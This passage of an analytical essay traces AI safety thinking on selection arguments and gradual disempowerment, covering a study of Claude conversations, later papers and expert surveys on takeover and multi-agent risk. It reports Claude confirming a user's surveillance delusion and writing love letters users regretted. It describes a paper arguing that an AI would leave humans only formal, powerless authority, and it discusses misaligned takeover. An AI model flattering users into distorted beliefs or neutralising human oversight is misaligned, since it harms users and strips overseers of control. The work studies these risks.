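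*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) began to supply some of the missing data. The study used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also co-written the 2025 paper.

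The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was following them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that a user had actually acted against their values. Some users immediately regretted sending romantic messages that Claude had written.

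Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, or whether more vulnerable people had started using it or leaving ratings.

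Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, as they had with GPT-4o's flattery. But conversations in which users had acted on the advice and showed regret got worse ratings. A developer that trained on early approval could therefore reward the behaviour before users discovered the harm.

But approval doesn't necessarily lead to strong selection. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts they had designed to elicit disempowering replies. They then picked the answers that a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will like, scored highest. This selection hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance was close to zero, at least for that preference model and those artificial prompts.

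The study measures something narrower than the 2025 paper described. A man who lets Claude write his love letters has given up some control over his life, but no institution has stopped needing him. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through teams of people and AIs. If such teams outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects the members' values less faithfully, then economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values. Sharma and colleagues can't test this with their data, which consist of single conversations and don't include who outcompeted whom.

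### Revival or replacement

Later writers kept the name and the outcome but often dropped competition as the cause. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes disempowerment to institutions that focus on conspicuous problems and neglect more serious ones. These institutions come to treat human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person taking advice from one AI, so it has no population for selection to act on. It defines disempowerment as what the person could have achieved alone, judged by their original goals, minus what they can expect to achieve after dealing with the AI.

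*The Veto Variable* (2026) goes furthest by deriving the 2025 paper's outcome for a single AI with no competitors, although it attributes the mechanism in that paper to "competitive selection among many systems." In its argument, the AI's goal is human welfare, but a human's power to overrule it is an obstacle whatever its goal. The AI's best strategy is therefore to leave people with formal authority that has no practical effect.

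In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the 2025 paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Workers and voters who expect to lose out may organise long before that happens. Kulveit and colleagues did discuss resistance, and argued that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. But Jedlička is right that history contains many reversals, and a movement that slowed automation would be a correction that their argument largely omits.

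On 19 October 2026, CBS News brought the idea to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. In the headline, CBS described the scenario as possibly the hardest to stop. The reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports coverage of AI. The article came almost two years after the paper and mainly shows that the paper's audience had grown.

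The paper brought one selection argument, that those who keep humans in charge lose to those who don't, to a machine-learning conference and then to national news. In that sense it continued the revival, although it came too late to have started it. But much of its success comes from a broader idea that doesn't depend on selection. *The Veto Variable* treats the loss of effective human authority as the real concern, however it happens. Someone who accepts that view would be only partly reassured to find that automated companies rarely displace their rivals.

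## Surveys, institutions and money in AI safety

Surveys can test part of the attention explanation. If much of the field had come to accept selection arguments, or if many people who already accepted them had joined, researchers' answers should have shifted towards those arguments.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (May 2024) interviewed AI safety researchers about how they expected things to go wrong. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked which technical research was most worth funding. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, also polled attendees.

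| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | What they were asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 AI safety researchers | How could AI most likely cause an existential catastrophe? |
| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 of the 515 researchers invited | Would solving this problem greatly reduce severe harm, and would $10 million bring real progress? |
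| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 experts from 37 countries | How much harm will this risk do within five years? |
| Summit poll | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Should this risk get more or fewer resources? |

### Takeover and competition

In the interviews, takeover by a misaligned AI was still the most common story. Seven of the 17 people accepted it to some degree and two openly disagreed. The interviewer did not cover every topic with everyone, so the other eight did not necessarily reject it. Only two people discussed whether one AI or many would end up in control, and both thought one was more likely. Four expected a fast takeoff and one did not. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the sample probably understates support for the takeover story.

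Some people came closer to a selection argument. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running an economy that barely needs people. Eventually it stops making sense for people to be in charge, and they end up in something like a wildlife preserve. David Krueger, who later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", expected the world's failure to solve coordination problems to eventually result in "basically an out-of-control replicator". He thought the usual picture of a superintelligence described that result reasonably well.

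Krueger also thought it highly plausible that AI could go from disrupting society to running out of control in less than a month. He combined a fast takeoff with a replicator, though doubt about a fast takeoff may have led many other people back to selection arguments.

Competition did better in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), assuming companies and governments carried on as usual. "Competitive dynamics" averaged 3.49, tied for first with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The tie means little, though, because the fifth-ranked risk, false information, averaged 3.44.

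The probabilities of catastrophe differed more. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing harm on that scale by 2030, about the same as misaligned AI (about 17%) and lower than dangerous capabilities (21.5%).

They were also fairly hopeful about correcting it. If companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 7%, a fall of more than half. The estimate fell to 9% for misalignment and 12% for dangerous capabilities. But these estimates assume the effort takes place, and Saeri and colleagues warn that racing puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules, which could undermine both the companies and the governments.

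Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and only 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When all 272 chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. The study defined the term as a race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems. Such a race can happen without selection, as the example of two hurrying developers showed.

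### Research on many agents

O'Brien and colleagues found more enthusiasm for studying groups of AIs. They scored each research area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, then multiplied the two averages. Tractability meant how far $10 million over two years would advance the area. Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30, which was true of only one other category of research. Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems ranked seventh, and multi-agent security ranked eighth, with a score of about 18.3 (4.57 × 4.00) out of a possible 25.

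The list is presented as the top 30 of 105 areas, but it is the top 30 of 76, because 29 areas were excluded for having too few ratings. Small changes in the ratings could also alter the ranking, since only six or seven people rated each of the highest-placed multi-agent areas. If one person who gave multi-agent security 5 for importance had given it 3, the area would have dropped from eighth to fourteenth. Because people rated the categories they knew best, many of the multi-agent scores probably came from researchers who already worked on the subject.

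A high score doesn't imply support for selection arguments. To count as important, an area only had to significantly reduce the risk of an event that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. A crash among trading agents could easily cause losses on that scale without any agent outcompeting another.

O'Brien and colleagues settled their list of areas in late 2024, before Hammond and colleagues published their report on multi-agent risks. Researchers therefore already recognised the subject as part of the field when companies had deployed few advanced multi-agent systems.

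The Delphi study's definition of "multi-agent risks" mentions selection pressures alongside conflict, collusion, cascading failures and security holes. The category ranked outside the top five for both severity and overall concern. Far more experts claimed to know about multi-agent risks (109) than about competition, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the ranking.

In the written comments, one expert feared that people would lose track of millions of agents but depend on them too heavily to switch them off, and compared releasing them to releasing "a virus or invasive species". The same person also listed misaligned AI as a top concern, "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons". Another was less worried about a sudden takeoff by the first human-level AI than about many such systems working together. A third thought multi-agent systems mostly made other risks worse. Saeri and colleagues chose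 these excerpts partly because they were clear and distinctive, so they can't show how common each view was.

### The summit poll

The summit poll is only weak evidence that the takeover story has lost ground. Asked whether misaligned AI takeover should get more or fewer resources, attendees gave an average answer of −0.14 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Fifty-one people voting for no change and eight for "less" would have produced the same average.

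Responses also varied with people's AI timelines. The organisers asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those who answered later leaned clearly towards fewer. The average therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group came to the meeting.

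Someone who voted for fewer resources may have thought that the problem already gets plenty of money compared with others, not that takeover is unlikely. Kulveit suspected that attendees had read the question differently. Some probably wanted everything to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget and so had to vote against something.

Attendees most wanted more work on AI-enabled *human* takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and keep it, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. The average was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. This doesn't signal a return to selection arguments, because a dictatorship that nobody can challenge is much closer to Bostrom's singleton, with people in charge instead of a machine, and the usual remedy is to preserve competition for power, not suppress it.

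Kulveit objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, pointed them to memos by some of its most prominent proponents, polled them, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. Human takeover was a major theme of those memos. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had also taken part in the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, listed five other clusters: MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a group concerned with multi-agent and social problems that included Kulveit and himself. He was less bothered by who was invited than by the averaging of their answers, because he thought only a few people in each cluster were original thinkers and a large meeting mixed their answers with everyone else's.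 He thought a better test of diversity was whether the strongest critics from each cluster were invited, and named Hendrycks as the probable choice for academic machine learning.

The organisers accepted that the agenda and the popular memos had stressed human takeover, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had decided which memos became popular. Neither side could show how much reading the memos had changed the answers. Ngo's most relevant remark for selection arguments may be that his own cluster was not yet very well defined. Three years after Hendrycks's paper, the people most sympathetic to thinking about many interacting AIs did not clearly form a school of thought.

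### Why the answers don't form a trend

The surveys asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily show a change in opinion. Takeover dominated in 2023, multi-agent research became popular by early 2025, competition tied for first place later that year, and takeover lost support in 2026. One researcher could have given all of these answers without changing her mind. She might think takeover is the most likely way for AI to end civilisation, that $10 million would achieve a lot in multi-agent testing, that racing will do great harm by 2030, and that research on takeover already has enough money.

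The groups differ as much as the questions do. The interviews and the summit involved people who already took existential risk seriously. The Delphi panel included specialists in discrimination, privacy and the environment, and only nine of its members worked at frontier AI companies. The 2020 survey also differed because its main question assumed a catastrophe.

Even identical surveys of the same field could not answer the main question of whether views shifted because researchers changed their minds or because new ones joined. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers take selection arguments seriously. If another 100 join over the next few years, 30 of whom take the arguments seriously, and nobody changes their mind, the share doubles from 10% to 20%. It would also double if nobody joined and 10 of the original sceptics were persuaded. The Price equation separates these same two kinds of change. A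 survey can separate them only if it follows the same people over time, or at least asks them what they used to think, as the 2020 survey did.

### Institutions and money

Some of the institutions behind the revival were founded before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot have been a response to the rush of rival chatbots that followed it. The Cooperative AI Foundation dates from 2021. In 2022, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Kulveit helped start the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague, which studies how humans and AIs behave in large interacting systems.

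Selection arguments had a larger audience after ChatGPT. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Hendrycks's *Time* article, which opened with that warning, came out the next day. The warning gave no mechanism by which AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it without having heard of selection arguments. It therefore brought attention to Hendrycks's argument for reasons unrelated to the argument's premises.

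The decline of older institutions explains less. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, when Hendrycks's paper was already a year old. The institute had also supported both traditions. Bostrom, who developed the singleton argument, founded it, but Hanson had been an associate and Kulveit had worked there.

MIRI changed its work more than it declined. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which took the takeover argument to a general audience. The larger audience for AI risk therefore also helped the takeover argument, the main rival of selection arguments. If selection arguments gained ground relative to takeover, a larger audience alone can't explain why.

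Several people in AI safety who were interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* said the field was too insular, relied too much on theory, had too little independent thinking, or had neglected policy. If they were right, the field could have ignored an argument for years without anyone refuting it, and outsiders could have revived it because they didn't share the field's habits.

Funders seem to have cared more about other topics than selection. O'Brien and colleagues describe a call for proposals by Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, that closed in April 2025 and offered $40 million across 21 research areas. They name two of these areas, experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, both of which concern what a single model does. Open Philanthropy also gave $25 million for tests of how well AI agents perform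 consequential real-world tasks. These tests would help anyone studying agents, but the money was not for studying selection.

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for places to test multi-agent systems. So a ranking based on six or seven people's scores could influence where millions of dollars go, and the resulting papers would then look like independent evidence of interest.

### How large the revival is

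Publications on the subject are hard to count because there is no agreed list of what to include. Critch's production web argument can be made without the word "evolution", and some papers that use the word are about algorithms unrelated to competition between AIs. A count limited to research papers mainly about evolution in populations of AI systems, or of AIs and humans together, gives at least two in 2023 (by Hendrycks and by the biologist Paul Rainey), two in 2024 (Boudry and Friederich's reply and the donor-game experiment), one in 2025 (the Hugging Face family trees) and seven in 2026.

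The seven papers are Harris's theory of self-designing AIs, Lo and Zhao's model, its companion on socialisation, "Evolvable AI", the simulated market, the prisoner's dilemma tournament and the one on the evolutionary origin of values. The count certainly misses some papers, recent ones are easier to find, and AI research as a whole grew quickly over these years. Still, if the pattern is roughly right, most of the research came in 2026, three years after the revival is supposed to have begun. The 2023 revival consisted mainly of one paper and the discussion of it.

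The broader literature also gives selection little attention. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from a review that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. In the resulting list, selection pressures get only two words, in the definition of one category. Their discussion uses "Gradual Disempowerment" to explain why power might concentrate once economies and states stop needing people, but this is the part of that paper's argument that depends least on selection. They don't cite Hendrycks's evolutionary paper.

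In *Quillette* in May 2026, Boudry complained that the debate about catastrophic risk paid surprisingly little attention to natural selection. His complaint deserves some weight because he had spent several years arguing against Hendrycks, and a critic usually has reason to make his target look important.

### New facts and new people

The two explanations overlap if new people entered the field because of new facts. A biologist who took up AI after watching thousands of people copy and modify open-weight models would fit both explanations.

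Not every newcomer fits this description. Rainey's paper, on how humans and AI might together become a single unit of selection, appeared in early 2023, too soon after ChatGPT to have been a response to it. Economists were involved from the start, since Hanson was making the argument in the 1990s.

The newcomers of 2026 fit better, since Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, like Lo and Zhao, pointed to recent AI systems. But authors nearly always introduce their work with recent developments, and these authors were applying theory they already used to a new subject. Szathmáry had written about major evolutionary transitions since the 1990s, and Lo, a financial economist at MIT, had applied evolutionary ideas to markets since at least 2004.

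People may turn to AI because the systems have become impressive, but that improvement doesn't make harmful traits more likely to spread. The release of many competing models supports one premise of the selection argument, but not the premises about harm and correction, which most needed evidence in 2023.
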